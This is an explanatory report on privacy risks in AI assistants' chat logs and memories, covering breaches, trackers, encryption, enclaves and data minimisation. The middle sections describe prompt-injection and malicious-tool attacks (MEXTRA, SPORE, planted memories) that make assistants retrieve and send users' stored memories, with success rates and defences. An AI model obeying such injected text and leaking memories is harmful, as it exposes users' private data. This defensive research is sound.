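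In one of the three breaches, the theft may have taken place before the provider had anything to delete, in which case its retention period made no difference. In the other two, some of the stolen requests had the Zero Data Retention setting. Moore commented that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". None of the three providers knew of the theft until Dragos told them.

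Dragos also found suppliers on an open marketplace that offered models at the lowest price and recorded the prompts they received. One person in France took passwords from two of the prompts and tried by hand to log in to a server with them.

A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name, opened secret links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked as Zero Data Retention or no data collection. An automated safety scanner might open links without keeping the text, so this alone does not prove storage. Stronger evidence came 24 days after one prompt, when somebody posted its link in a workplace chat and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so the person who posted it must have had a stored copy.

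OpenRouter responded on 22 November by removing three providers and withdrawing Zero Data Retention status from 125 of the model services it lists. It also notified customers who might have been affected. Neither company has named the providers, so users cannot check whether their prompts went to them. The test may also understate the problem, because it detects only people who use what they have stolen, and not those who copy prompts to train a model or simply to read them.

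### Trackers on the chat page

Copies can also leave through the web page where the user reads the chat. Like most commercial websites, chat platforms load scripts from analytics and advertising companies. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) checked whether those scripts received any of the conversation on 42 platforms, of which 25 were general chatbots and 17 specialised in education, health or law.

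The researchers opened free accounts between 6 and 20 May 2026, accepted the cookie requests and left the privacy settings unchanged. On each general chatbot, they asked about the weather, started a new chat to ask for a dentist, and then moved between the two chats. One prompt on the health tools described anxiety and an interest in medication, and one on the legal tools concerned immigration status. They recorded all the traffic leaving the browser and searched it for the prompt, the platform's title for the chat, and the account's email address. They counted a leak only when the data went to a tracking company outside the platform's corporate group.

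| Platforms | Checked | Sent chat titles | Sent whole prompts | Sent titles and email address | Sent both to the same company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 25 | 13 | 4 | 11 | 8 |
| Specialised | 17 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 42 | 21 | 9 | 19 | 15 |

The totals for leaking services count iAsk twice, once as a study tool and once for its companion mode. Counting it once leaves 20 services that sent titles and eight that sent prompts, and about half of the platforms still leaked something.

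A chat title can be as revealing as the prompt, because the platform writes it as a summary of what the user asked. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent the title and the user's email address in the same request to Meta and to ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. ChatGPT sent titles to Meta and email addresses to Google, so neither company received both from ChatGPT. Across the general chatbots, Google received more than 40% of all tracking traffic.

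To find out how the scripts obtained the text, Bekos and colleagues used a modified Chromium browser that logs every action a script takes. Analytics scripts routinely read the page title, which on a shopping site might be "Men's Running Shoes". Chat platforms use the conversation title as the page title, and moving to another chat counts as visiting a new page, so the script reads the title and sends it. All nine platforms in this part of the study leaked when the user moved to an earlier chat, and six leaked as soon as the user submitted a prompt.

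You.com put the prompt in the web address, where every script on the page could read it. Microsoft's Clarity, which lets website owners replay visitors' sessions, read the text directly from the input boxes on ZenoChat and Writesonic.

The platforms installed these scripts themselves, so whether this counts as a breach depends on what their users had agreed to. Several platforms stated in their privacy notices that they did not sell or share data for targeted advertising, while advertising scripts on their pages collected chat titles. Bekos and colleagues suggest that the platforms may not fully understand what the scripts collect. Their evidence is consistent with that, since the scripts worked as they do on any other site.

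The researchers tested from only one location in the eastern United States, ran one session for each type of account, and did not test what happens when a user refuses cookies. They measured what reached the trackers but could not see how the recipients used it or how long they kept it, and a chat platform's retention period has no effect on the recipients' copies.

ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers before the study ended, and TheLawGPT changed its settings after the researchers reported the leak. Users can also block tracking scripts in the browser, which would have prevented every leak in the study. Providers can take the simple first step of giving every chat page the same title and showing the real one only inside the page, though this would not stop a tool that reads all the visible text.

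### Encryption with keys the user holds

Some providers have designed their stores so that they cannot read them. Lumo, an assistant that the Swiss company Proton launched in July 2025, encrypts saved chats with keys that only the user can unlock. According to Proton, it works as follows:

1. When the user logs in, their device uses the password to unlock a private key. Proton stores that key only in encrypted form and never receives the password itself.
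2. The device encrypts each question for the journey to Proton. The server that runs the model decrypts it, writes an answer and sends that back encrypted.
3. The device encrypts the chat with a key that the user's private key protects, then uploads the result for storage.
4. When the user opens the chat on another device, that device downloads the encrypted copy and decrypts it after login.

Someone who copied Lumo's chat database would therefore get text they could not read. The same approach would have left the 300 million Chat & Ask AI messages unreadable, even with the faulty Firebase rules.

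The server can no longer search the stored chats, so the user's device has to download and search them itself. The server cannot store ordinary embeddings either, because embedding inversion would recover much of the text. A background process such as ChatGPT's dreaming would have to run on the user's device while the device was switched on. A user who resets a forgotten password without a recovery phrase, recovery file or trusted device permanently loses access to old chats, because Proton has no spare key.

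Abuse monitoring also becomes harder. The provider can still check messages while the model processes them, but it cannot go back through the saved chats of an account that turns out to belong to a stalker or a fraudster.

The server still handles each question, and any memory the device adds to the prompt, in readable form while it generates the answer. An intruder on that server could collect new conversations, and a court could order the provider to start recording them. Proton also supplies the web page where users enter their password, so a malicious version of that page could capture it. User-held keys protect items already in the store but not those that arrive during an intrusion.

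### Servers that prove they keep nothing

Another approach, confidential computing, protects the prompt while the model processes it by running the software inside an enclave on the server. Attestation lets the user's device check what that software is before sending anything. Recall's enclave protects data from other programs on the user's PC, but a server enclave also has to protect it from the company that operates the machine.

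Apple has used a version of this since October 2024. When a request is too demanding for the AI model on an iPhone or Mac, the device sends it to Private Cloud Compute, a set of servers that Apple built for the purpose. In Apple's description, a request passes through these steps:

1. The device asks for the attestations of several servers. An attestation is a statement, signed by the server's hardware, that identifies exactly which software the server started with.
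2. The device compares this with a public log of the software Apple has released. If a version does not appear in the log, the device refuses to use that server.
3. The device encrypts the request with keys belonging to the servers it has approved. The equipment that routes the request sees only encrypted data, and a relay run by another company hides the user's network address from Apple.
4. One of the approved servers decrypts the request, runs the model and returns an encrypted answer.
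5. The server deletes the request. It also discards its storage key whenever it restarts, which makes any leftover data unreadable. Apple left out the remote-access tools and general logging that engineers would normally use to inspect a server.

The public log deters Apple from quietly installing software that records requests, because outside researchers can examine every version that devices will accept.

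If a server keeps no data between requests, the assistant's memory must be stored somewhere else, usually on the user's device, which sends the relevant parts with each request. The provider also loses the chats it would use to investigate abuse, trace faults and train models. It can run an abuse filter inside the enclave, but human reviewers cannot read the flagged text unless the design lets it leave the enclave, which would again expose users' chats.

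Confidential computing also depends on the security of the chips. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack using a device that cost less than $1,000 to build. They attached it to a server's memory, watched the encrypted traffic and recovered the secret key an Intel processor uses to sign its attestations. Anyone with that key can make an ordinary computer pass as an enclave and receive prompts that users believe are protected. The researchers did not attack Apple's servers, which use Apple's own chips.

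TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine, so a dishonest hosting company, like the marketplace sellers who recorded prompts in the Dragos test, could use it but a remote attacker could not. An attestation therefore gives a user less assurance when the seller is unknown than when it is a company that guards its data centres.

Confer, an assistant from Signal's co-founder Moxie Marlinspike, combines user-held keys, which protect saved chats, with an enclave that protects prompts while they are being processed. The table shows how each design handles the exposures described above.

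| Exposure | User-held keys alone | Attested enclave that keeps nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Open chat database or storage bucket | The thief gets unreadable text | The server leaves no chats to take |
| Open server logs | No protection if the server logs readable prompts | Protected if the logs leave out the text |
| Prompts copied on entry to the provider | Depends on where the provider decrypts them | The thief gets unreadable text |
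| Trackers on the chat page | No protection | No protection |

Neither design protects against trackers, which, like malicious browser extensions, read the page after the browser has decrypted it. A provider could use the strongest encryption available and still send every chat title to an advertising company.

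## Getting stored memories out through the assistant

Encryption cannot hide stored memories from the assistant, which has to read them to use them. To get data out of an ordinary database, an attacker needs a password or a flaw in its defences. An AI tool adds another route, because it has permission to read the user's memories and can often send emails, open links or call other companies' services. An attacker who gets the right text into its prompt may be able to make it fetch the memories and send them out, without breaking into anything.

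### From a web page to a leak

A leak of this kind usually happens in three stages:

1. Untrusted text enters the prompt. It might come from an email that the user wants summarised, a web page, a shared document or an outside tool's reply. Any of these can carry a prompt injection, which the model may obey.
2. The assistant retrieves memories. If the product uses a standing profile, the memories are already in the prompt. If it searches the store, the attacker's text can change what it searches for.
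3. Private content leaves. The assistant may write it into an email, a reply that the attacker can see, or a tool call, which is a request to an outside service with details such as a date and a place. Opening a web page can be enough, because the address that the assistant requests reaches the owner of the site and can itself contain data.

Assistants do all these things in normal use, so a log of who read the store may show nothing unusual.

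Paul (2026), in *The Memory Heist*, showed that Claude could leak stored user details. Claude wrote a daily summary of the user's recent conversations, received it at the start of every new chat, and could search the full history. Paul combined this memory with Claude's built-in web browsing. During an ordinary-looking conversation, Claude sent Paul's name, employer and home town (a common answer to security questions) to a server standing in for an attacker's. Nothing in the chat showed that this had happened. Paul considers the memory system secure on its own and attributes the leak to combining it with browsing. Jarin and colleagues found that Gemini disclosed stored attributes by email to an outside recipient.

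### Extracting records with queries alone

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) describes MEXTRA, an attack carried out only by typing queries. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that keeps every user's records in one shared store. In the basic version, the attacker knows what the agent is for but nothing about how it works.

The researchers tested the MEXTRA attack on two agents that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, each with 200 stored records. One agent answered clinicians' questions about electronic health records, and the other shopped on a simulated website. Each record paired an earlier user's query with the agent's solution. For every new query, the agent retrieved the most similar records and used them as examples. The researchers asked the agent to output those examples in a form that fitted its normal work, using 30 variations of the request written by another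 model.

The 30 prompts extracted 50 private queries from the health agent and 26 from the shopping agent. The health agent retrieved four records per prompt and the shopping agent three, so the prompts could have reached 120 and 90 records. However, many prompts retrieved the same records, and only 55 and 27 different ones reached the model. MEXTRA therefore extracted nearly every record that reached the model, and was limited by how few different records the search retrieved. An attacker who had worked out how the agent ranked its records could vary the prompts' topics to retrieve more of them. In one test with 50 prompts, this raised the number of different records retrieved from 35 to 84, although the agent then failed to output many of them.

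The paper acknowledges that separating memory by user would limit the attack. ChatGPT and similar assistants already attach memories to individual accounts, so MEXTRA mainly threatens agents shared across a whole hospital or company. The exact figures are also a weak guide to current models because GPT-4o dates from 2024.

### A malicious tool that gets past user separation

Separating memories by user stops a stranger's query from reaching them, but the user's own assistant can still pass them to a tool. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called SPORE that uses this route. The attacker offers their own tool, such as a weather service, in a marketplace where other people's agents can pick it up, and can later change what the tool's server returns. The attacker can also practise on the agent from an ordinary account, but cannot see its instructions,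 its model's parameters or anyone else's memories.

SPORE targets agents that search their memory automatically whenever new text arrives, including a tool's reply. A malicious reply steers the search, and the agent then includes the memories it finds in its next call to the tool. Earlier methods put the search topic in the same reply as the instruction to include the memories. The instruction's wording distorted the search, so the agent kept retrieving the same few records. SPORE sends the topic and the instruction separately and chooses each new topic to reach records that earlier searches missed.

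Gao and colleagues tested the attack on an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The victim's store held 200 records from a public collection of medical consultations.

| How often the user's requests called the malicious tool | Records extracted |
|---|---|
| 200 times | 80.0% |
| 20 times, with each session continuing on other subjects | 47.0% |
| 5 times, on the same terms | 25.0% |
| Once, on the same terms | 14.0% |
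| Once, leaving a planted memory, followed by 200 ordinary requests in new sessions | 76.5% |

The strongest earlier method extracted 30.0% with 200 calls, and MEXTRA's method, adapted to work through a tool, extracted 3.0%.

The last row of the table is the most worrying, because a user who tried the tool once would lose about three-quarters of the store over the following sessions. The loss depends on what the user asks next. Those 200 requests concerned the same routine subject as the planted memory, so the agent was likely to retrieve it. When the requests had little to do with that subject, the figure fell to 42.0%.

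In SPORE's test with 200 calls, the agent answered only 61.5% of the user's requests properly, so a user would probably have noticed that something was wrong here too. On private test copies of Dify and Coze, two commercial platforms for building agents, SPORE extracted between 29.5% and 67.5% of the records. If the tool requires users to log in, the attacker may also learn whose records they are.

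### What the assistant can retrieve limits the loss

An intruder who copies a memory store gets all of it, whereas an attacker working through the assistant gets only what the assistant retrieves. If the assistant makes *q* retrievals of *k* memories each from a store of *n* memories, then

loss ≤ min(*qk*, *n*)

In MEXTRA's attack on the health agent, *qk* was 120 and *n* was 200, so the number of retrievals limited how many records the attack could extract. Increasing the store from 50 records to 500 less than doubled the number extracted, from 31 to 59 for the health agent and from 18 to 34 for the shopping agent. The share extracted therefore fell from 62% to 12% for the health agent and from 36% to 7% for the shopping agent.

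By contrast, SPORE with 200 calls had a *qk* of up to 3,000 for a store of only 200 records, because each call could start a series of up to five, with three records retrieved each time. Only the size of the store then capped how many records could leak. Retrieving fewer records at a time still reduced the leak, which was about 60% with two records per search and 90.5% with six.

Limiting the total number of memories an assistant can send out caps the loss, whereas limiting each search only slows the attacker down. If an assistant may pass at most ten different memories a day to outside services and an attacker controls it for 20 days, the loss is at most 200 memories. An intruder who copied the three-year store in the earlier example during the same 20 days would get 44,600 items. Neither experiment tested a daily limit, and such a limit would interfere with some useful requests, such as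 compiling a year's expenses from old chats and emailing them to an accountant.

Limiting how many memories an assistant retrieves at once doesn't make a large store safe. If the limit is ten, an attacker who can steer the search may get ten memories about health and debt rather than recipes. In products that put a standing profile into every prompt, as ChatGPT did in 2025, a single retrieval exposes the whole profile. The limit also doesn't stop an infostealer, which copies the files without going through the assistant.

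### Planted memories that act later

Memory lets a malicious web page affect an assistant after the page's text has left the conversation, because the assistant may save part of the text and act on it weeks later, when the user has forgotten the page. In a hypothetical case Microsoft described in June 2026, a user opens a shared document with hidden instructions, and the assistant reads it but does nothing unusual. Days later, in an unrelated conversation, the instructions take effect and the assistant updates its memory with the attacker's text. From then on, the attacker receives every change to the user's schedule. Microsoft based the case on reports from three outside security researchers.

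*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) measured how long a planted memory stays dangerous. The researchers built an email assistant and sent it one malicious email. The email was designed to leave an instruction in memory that would take effect when the user mentioned money, health, legal matters, tax or identity documents. A program refined the emails against a copy of the assistant, and the researchers tested them on conversations the program had not seen. An attack counted as successful only if the assistant emailed the attacker all the personal details in the user's message.

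After 100 harmless sessions, the attack still succeeded in 80% to 100% of trials with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the type of memory. With GPT-5-mini, the range was 15% to 85%. The results for some memory types varied greatly with the order of the harmless sessions. The attacker knew the assistant's instructions and how its memory worked, which a real attacker might have to find out by experiment.

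This attack takes what the user writes after the email arrives, so deleting old chats does little to stop it. A planted memory lengthens the earlier calculation's dwell time, *D*, which lasts until somebody removes the entry. If memories from outside sources expired after 30 days, *D* would normally be at most 30 days. However, *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which later memory updates renewed the planted text, and each renewal could restart the 30 days.

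A planted memory can also be a false fact or preference that leads the assistant to give bad advice. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a single email from an attacker who never interacts with the victim's agent. The attack succeeded only if the agent saved the false memory, gave no hint of it in its reply, and was influenced by it in a later session. The researchers trained a model to write such emails by having it practise on a stand-in agent.

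When the agent checked email in the background, the attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% on an agent built with Anthropic's software and its model Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the user was present and had asked for the check, the rates were 75.0% and 48.2%. Simple handwritten attacks failed every time on both models, so testing only with such attacks would give false reassurance. The researchers kept only test cases in which the false memory changed GPT-5.4's behaviour when inserted directly, whereas many false memories in real use would have no effect.

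All of these attacks were the work of researchers, and the studies do not measure how often criminals use them.

### What the defences achieve

Instructions and filters help, but they leave a good deal of risk. Gao and colleagues reduced SPORE's share from 80.0% to 32.5% by telling the agent not to send private data to tools, and to 54.0% by using another model to check the tool's replies for malicious instructions. A detector that Zhang and colleagues tried on incoming emails missed about 92% of the malicious ones.

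Stricter rules protect stored memories better but make the assistant less useful. Das and colleagues tested four rules. The table shows the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a memory that the assistant searches by embedding. Usefulness is the average success rate on seven kinds of ordinary email and memory tasks.

| Rule | Attacks that succeeded | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% |
| Cut each memory to 80 characters | 30% | 89% |
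| Save only what the user typed | 5% | 89% |
| Save nothing from a session that has read email | 5% | 71% |
| Block sending in any session that has read email or memories derived from it | 0% | 71% |

Saving only the user's own messages seems to be the best compromise here, but the assistant then mostly forgets its own earlier suggestions, such as a plan it drew up for the coming weeks. Success on tasks that rely on those suggestions fell from 95% to 25%. Blocking all sending separates the risky tasks most thoroughly, but the assistant then cannot read an email and answer it without the user stepping in, which is much of what people want from an email assistant.

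Origin labels allow a finer rule, in which the software records where each memory came from and restricts what the assistant may do based on memories from outside. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, tested six models as a simulated back-office assistant that paid invoices and sent reports, with 150 planted items per model. Without a defence, between 2% and 93% of the items later caused a wrong action, depending on the model. Showing the labels to the model reduced this to 0% or 1% for four models, but the rate was still 15% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. When the surrounding software enforced the labels, no planted item caused a wrong action unless the simulated user approved it. This supports Microsoft's advice that ordinary software, rather than instructions to the model, should control access to memory.

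Even with no attacker, enforcement lowered the share of requests that the assistant completed correctly without involving the user to 86% for every model, from between 89% and 100%. The user had to confirm or supply each outside fact once, such as a supplier's new bank account, and the software then treated it as the user's own. The extra work for the user therefore depends on how many outside facts the assistant relies on, not on how many requests it handles.

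Asking users to approve a payment or an email works only if they read the request. Llama often proposed the planted value, so many bad requests reached the user. When the simulated user approved one bad request in ten, 4.7% of the planted items succeeded, and when the user approved half, 15.3% did. The other five models stayed at 4% or below even when the user approved half. These attack figures are probably too low, because Motwani's planted texts were fixed and simple, and real users may be more careless or may not know the right answer.

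A record of what the agent has done can also expose an attack. When Zhang and colleagues added a request to the user's prompt that the agent list what it had checked and done, the attack's full success rate on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 fell from 75.0% to 1.8%, mostly because the agent's reply now revealed the attack. The agent still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so the user would have to read the reply and delete the entry. Background checks often produce no reply. Microsoft 365 Copilot writes memory updates to a log that a company's security staff can search, but Microsoft gives no figures for how many attacks this catches.

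Origin labels do less against SPORE, where the stolen memories are genuine and mostly come from the user. Gao and colleagues propose sorting memories by sensitivity and giving each tool only the kinds it needs, but they have not tested the idea. A weather service could then learn the user's city but not a diagnosis. A malicious appointment service could still get medical records, because it has a good reason to ask for them.

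Labels can also disappear as a model rewrites its memories. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that models paraphrase and combine text, and that treating everything they derive from outside text as untrusted could block much of their useful work. *MemLineage* (2026) attaches the label to the memory entry, so the label survives from one session to the next. Motwani found that merging can cause problems even with labels. When the software merged a user's answer with an untrusted note on the same subject, the answer became untrusted too, and careful models asked the user for it again.

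Removing a planted memory is harder than blocking it. In Motwani's undefended tests, between 67% and 93% of the saved items remained after the software withdrew the malicious documents, because the assistant's notes did not record their source. When the notes had source labels, none remained, though Motwani did not check how many legitimate memories were also removed. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) did check this in *MEMSECBENCH*, using 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. The planted content stayed in memory in 84.2% of runs and led to the intended harm in 50.3%. When the researchers asked the agents to clean up, only 56.1% of the poisoned runs ended with the planted content gone or harmless and every required legitimate memory intact.

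## Storing less, and what that costs in usefulness

Facts that an AI tool never saves cannot leak from a stolen laptop, an open database or the assistant itself, and nobody has to track down copies of them later. Data minimisation means collecting and keeping only the personal data that a stated purpose needs. It helps most before the tool saves anything, because a retention period doesn't help until it ends. Storing less also makes the assistant less useful, and how much less depends on which data it does without.

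### Limiting what the tool records

The simplest method is to leave recording off until the user turns it on. Computer History is off by default, as are OpenAI's memories for Codex, and Microsoft's Recall asks for permission before it saves snapshots. If one user in ten turns a feature on, a breach of the data it stores exposes nothing about the other nine.

Users cannot always tell whether a tool's memory is on by default. One OpenAI help page for the Atlas browser said people could opt in to browser memories during setup, while OpenAI's *Web Browsing Settings on ChatGPT Atlas* said the memories were "turned on by default for new users". The pages may describe different versions, but someone who read only one could have been wrong about what Atlas was saving.

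A single switch also treats recipes and diagnoses the same way. Codex lets the user choose, for each thread, whether it can use existing memories and whether it can create new ones. Another setting keeps threads that used web search or outside tools out of memory, which would also block many of the planted memories that attackers rely on. But users have to think of the setting before they type something private.

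Lists of apps and sites need less day-to-day attention. A block list names the places the tool must not record, and an allow list names the only places it may. If someone visits 40 sensitive websites in a year and remembers to block 30, the tool records the other ten. With an allow list of five work programs, it records none of the 40, but it also saves nothing about the user's travel plans, and the user has to add every new program by hand. An allow list is safer because, when it is incomplete, the tool saves too little rather than too much.

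Either kind of list depends on the tool identifying what the user has open. According to Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*, Recall can filter out websites only in supported browsers such as Edge, Firefox, Opera and Chrome. The filter checks the site in the foreground or in the open tab, so parts of a blocked site can still appear in a snapshot when another page embeds them. Atlas users could hide a site from ChatGPT, which also stopped the browser from making memories of it. OpenAI suggested doing this for financial and medical sites.

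Lists that block particular apps or websites also miss private information that appears elsewhere. A user may block a clinic's website and then receive the appointment letter by email, and email is usually one of the programs people most want an assistant to remember.

### Filters and what gets past them

A filter selects data by its content rather than its location. The simplest filters search for patterns, such as 16 digits that fit the arithmetic check built into card numbers. Others look for a label suggesting that the value beside it is sensitive, and newer ones use a trained model to classify each passage.

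Recall's filter has let through sensitive data that it was meant to block. When the redesigned version reached testers, Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers* found that the filter worked on only two shopping sites. In August 2025, The Register's *Tested* found that Recall hid a bank account's number but saved its balance. In the same test, the filter let through a list of stored passwords unless the word "password" appeared on the screen, as TweakTown's *Microsoft Recall is still screenshotting sensitive data like credit cards and passwords* recounts. A filter that depends on that word would miss passwords pasted into a note without a label.

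Sensitive subjects are harder to filter out than numbers. OpenAI built filters into its Atlas browser to keep out identity numbers, addresses, medical records and financial information. But when Lena Cohen, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, tested Atlas soon after its launch, it remembered queries about sexual and reproductive health services and the name of a real doctor, according to Axios' *OpenAI's new browser sparks privacy, security concerns* (2025). Prosecutors in US states that restrict abortion have used such searches as evidence. The filters may have let the queries through because a search for a clinic is not a medical record.

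Even a filter that caught every identifier would leave a good deal behind. Suppose a user asks for help with a shift rota and some recipes, and the assistant saves this note:

> Packs at the sugar factory by the ferry landing. Needs Monday, Wednesday and Friday afternoons free for the machine, and has to limit fluids and potassium.

The note contains no name, number, address or diagnosis. A reader can still work out the following:

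- **The illness.** Three fixed sessions a week on a machine, with limits on fluids and potassium, point to dialysis for kidney failure.
- **The employer and the town.** A country has few sugar factories, and perhaps only one of them stands beside a ferry landing. A map search gives both.
- **The person.** Suppose the factory employs 400 people and one adult in 1,000 is on dialysis. The expected number of such workers is 0.4, so if there is one at all, the chance that there is only one is about 81%. A colleague would not need the arithmetic.

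Without the words about the ferry, a thief couldn't tell which of several factories the record refers to. But the assistant needs the afternoons and the dietary limits to write the rota and the recipes.

Lin and colleagues measured this conflict in an experiment called MemJoin. It uses 288 invented cases, each with a sensitive connection that can emerge when a system joins separate records. With one memory system, hiding the values in the memories that the model read cut disclosures from 13.9% of cases to none, but it also cut completed tasks from 20.2% to 5.2%. Removing only the cues that tied the records together cut disclosures to 5.6% and left completed tasks at 19.2%, though the assistant refused about twice as many requests. Both changes affected only what the model read, so an intruder who copied the store would still have got everything.

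### Summaries, task facts and project memories

A tool can also store less by summarising on the user's device and sending only the summary to the server. Atlas offered this on macOS 26, which kept the text of web pages on the Mac. The page never reaches the provider's logs or suppliers, so a breach there cannot expose it. However, the summary may contain the most revealing part of the page, and the computer has to run a model good enough to write it. Data kept on the device also needs the protections against infostealers that Computer History's summaries lack.

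HomeLLaMA, a research assistant for controlling devices in the home, goes further and keeps the whole user profile on local equipment. According to Lin and colleagues, it sends a cloud model only the current request, after disguising private details and getting the user's approval. A 25-day study in which ten people rated its personalisation shows that the design can work, but the study was too small to show how it compares with an ordinary cloud assistant.

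Some designs save only the facts that a task will need again. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) argues that a memory should preserve whatever would change a later decision. It criticises ordinary summaries for keeping vivid but irrelevant details and dropping small ones that matter. For the factory worker, this rule would save "not available Monday, Wednesday and Friday afternoons" for the rota and "low potassium, limited fluids" for the recipes. It would leave out the machine and the ferry, which neither task needs.

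Extracted facts can replace the raw log with little loss of accuracy, at least in shopping. *APeB* (2026) tested whether models could pick the product a person wanted, using either the raw history or a list of preferences that another model had drawn from it. Across 500 sessions, GPT-4.1-mini chose correctly 24.4% of the time from the preferences and 23.2% from the raw history. The figures were 24.8% and 22.9% for Qwen3-235B, and 25.3% and 25.4% for GPT-5.2. However, the extracting model had seen the shopper's current query and could select preferences relevant to it, whereas a memory system has to choose what to save before the query arrives.

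The main difficulty with saving only what a tool needs for its purpose is that a general assistant has no fixed purpose, so almost any fact might matter one day. One participant in the interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) wanted the model to remember "needed knowledge" but not habits or personal ways of speaking. Other participants decided never to mention certain subjects, which protects them but makes the assistant less helpful.

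One compromise is to store exact private values but keep them out of ordinary use. SP-Mem, which Lin and colleagues describe in *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (2026), searches a version of each memory with the private values removed and stores those values separately. It restores a value only if the task needs it and the user has agreed. Lin and colleagues note that their tests used invented people and simulated consent, so they do not show how often real users would click "yes" without reading.

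If an assistant keeps a separate memory for each project, a session about a holiday cannot retrieve anything stored about a divorce. With ten projects of equal size, an attacker who controls the assistant in one session can reach a tenth of the memories. Someone who copies the files or the database still gets all ten, so separation reduces what this kind of breach exposes only if the user deletes each project's memory when the project ends.

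Storing user context in separate compartments makes AI tools less useful for tasks that need information from more than one of them. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 130 phone tasks for an invented user, such as booking "my usual restaurant". In 26.9% of the tasks, the agent had to apply a preference from one app to a decision in another, so strict separation by app would remove the evidence it needed. Separation by broad subject, such as work, health and family, would probably break fewer tasks, but none of these studies measured this.

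### How MemPrivacy hides values from the cloud

The methods above mostly remove information. *MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) is a system meant to let a cloud service build and search a user's memory without ever seeing the private values in it. The team came from the memory-software company MemTensor, the phone maker Honor and Tongji University.

MemPrivacy divides personal information into four levels. Level 1 covers ordinary tastes and habits, which it leaves visible. Level 2 covers anything that could identify or locate a person, and level 3 covers information that could do serious harm, such as health and financial records. Level 4 covers passwords, session tokens and other secrets that give immediate access. The user chooses the level at which protection begins.

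Suppose the user writes "Send my epilepsy results to anna@example.org". The system then works as follows:

1. A small model on the device marks the private passages and gives each one a level and a type.
2. The device replaces each passage with a typed placeholder, so that the message reads "Send my HEALTH_1 results to EMAIL_1". It saves the list of placeholders and original values in a local database.
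3. The cloud service receives only the altered message. It writes its answer, and any memory that it saves contains the placeholders.
4. The device puts the original values back into the answer before the user sees it. It uses the same list in later sessions, so an old memory still makes sense.

The method depends on the small model finding the private passages. Chen and colleagues trained it on conversations written for 160 invented users and tested it on 40 others, whose 6,337 exchanges contained almost 30,000 private items. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 labelled the items, and six people checked the labels in the test set. A second test used 20 users from an existing benchmark, PersonaMem-v2, whose conversations each contained far fewer private items.

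The privacy score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of private items the model found with the share of passages it marked that were private. The best MemPrivacy model scored 86.0 on the new test and 94.5 on PersonaMem-v2. The best general models scored 78.4 on the new test (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 92.2 on PersonaMem-v2 (DeepSeek-V3.2 in reasoning mode). OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small model released in April 2026 for removing personal data from text, scored 35.5 and 85.3. It recognises only eight categories, so much of what the new test counted as private lay outside its scope.

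To test memory quality, Chen and colleagues connected three widely used memory systems to GPT-4.1 and asked 615 questions about the test users. The table shows the percentage each system answered correctly.

| Protection | LangMem | Mem0 | Memobase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 68.6 | 38.6 |
| Asterisks in place of private values | 38.7 | 26.8 | 21.6 |
| Placeholders without a type | 58.7 | 63.9 | 33.9 |
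| MemPrivacy, levels 2 to 4 | 64.1 | 67.9 | 37.9 |
| MemPrivacy, level 4 only | 65.3 | 68.3 | 38.5 |

MemPrivacy lowered scores by at most 1.3 percentage points here and 1.6 on PersonaMem-v2, whereas blanking out the values lowered them by 17 to 42 points in the main test. A memory system can do most of its work when a passage is identified only as an email address, without the address itself. But the result depends heavily on how well the passages are marked. When GPT-5.2 marked them instead, Mem0's score fell to 32.2.

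The privacy score measures how well the system detects private items. The study didn't test whether an attacker could recover what the system had hidden. A test user's conversations contained about 750 private items on average, and the best model scored 87.2% at finding them. If that score were simply the share of items found, about 96 items per user would still reach the cloud. The real number could differ because the scoring gives credit for partial matches. The conversations were also unusually full of private detail, and the same calculation for PersonaMem-v2 gives about six items per user.

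Placeholders hide values but not the links between them. A memory that links HEALTH_1 to fixed afternoons and a diet still reveals something about the illness. Lin and colleagues note that an observer could infer facts from placeholders that occur together or from what the agent does. The factory worker's limits on fluids and potassium might even count as a level 1 dietary habit, which MemPrivacy leaves visible.

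Hiding a value also prevents the cloud model from reasoning about it. The model can send results to EMAIL_1 without seeing the address, but it cannot determine whether a prawn curry is safe for someone whose allergy appears only as HEALTH_1. The user would have to lower the protection for the allergy, or a model on the device would have to check the recipe.

The list of original values stays on the device, where an infostealer may find it, and a second device cannot restore old memories without a copy of the list. Chen and colleagues measured a processing time of about two seconds per message on the dense test and under half a second on the other, but they used a data-centre processor, and a phone would probably take longer.

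### How much history personalisation needs

Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker, in *Search Engines and Data Retention* (2017), studied search engines that had changed how long they stored their logs after pressure from policymakers, and found little evidence that shorter storage made search results less accurate. Search logs pool the queries of millions of people, however, so an engine that deletes one person's old queries can still learn from everyone else's. An AI assistant that deletes the only record of a user's allergy can't recover it from other users' data.

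Asia Biega and colleagues studied something closer to personal memory in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (2020). They cut down the histories that recommender systems use to suggest items such as films. Average recommendation quality did not necessarily fall by much, but it fell more for some users than for others. A company that reports only the average could therefore claim that minimisation did little harm while a minority of users got noticeably worse recommendations.

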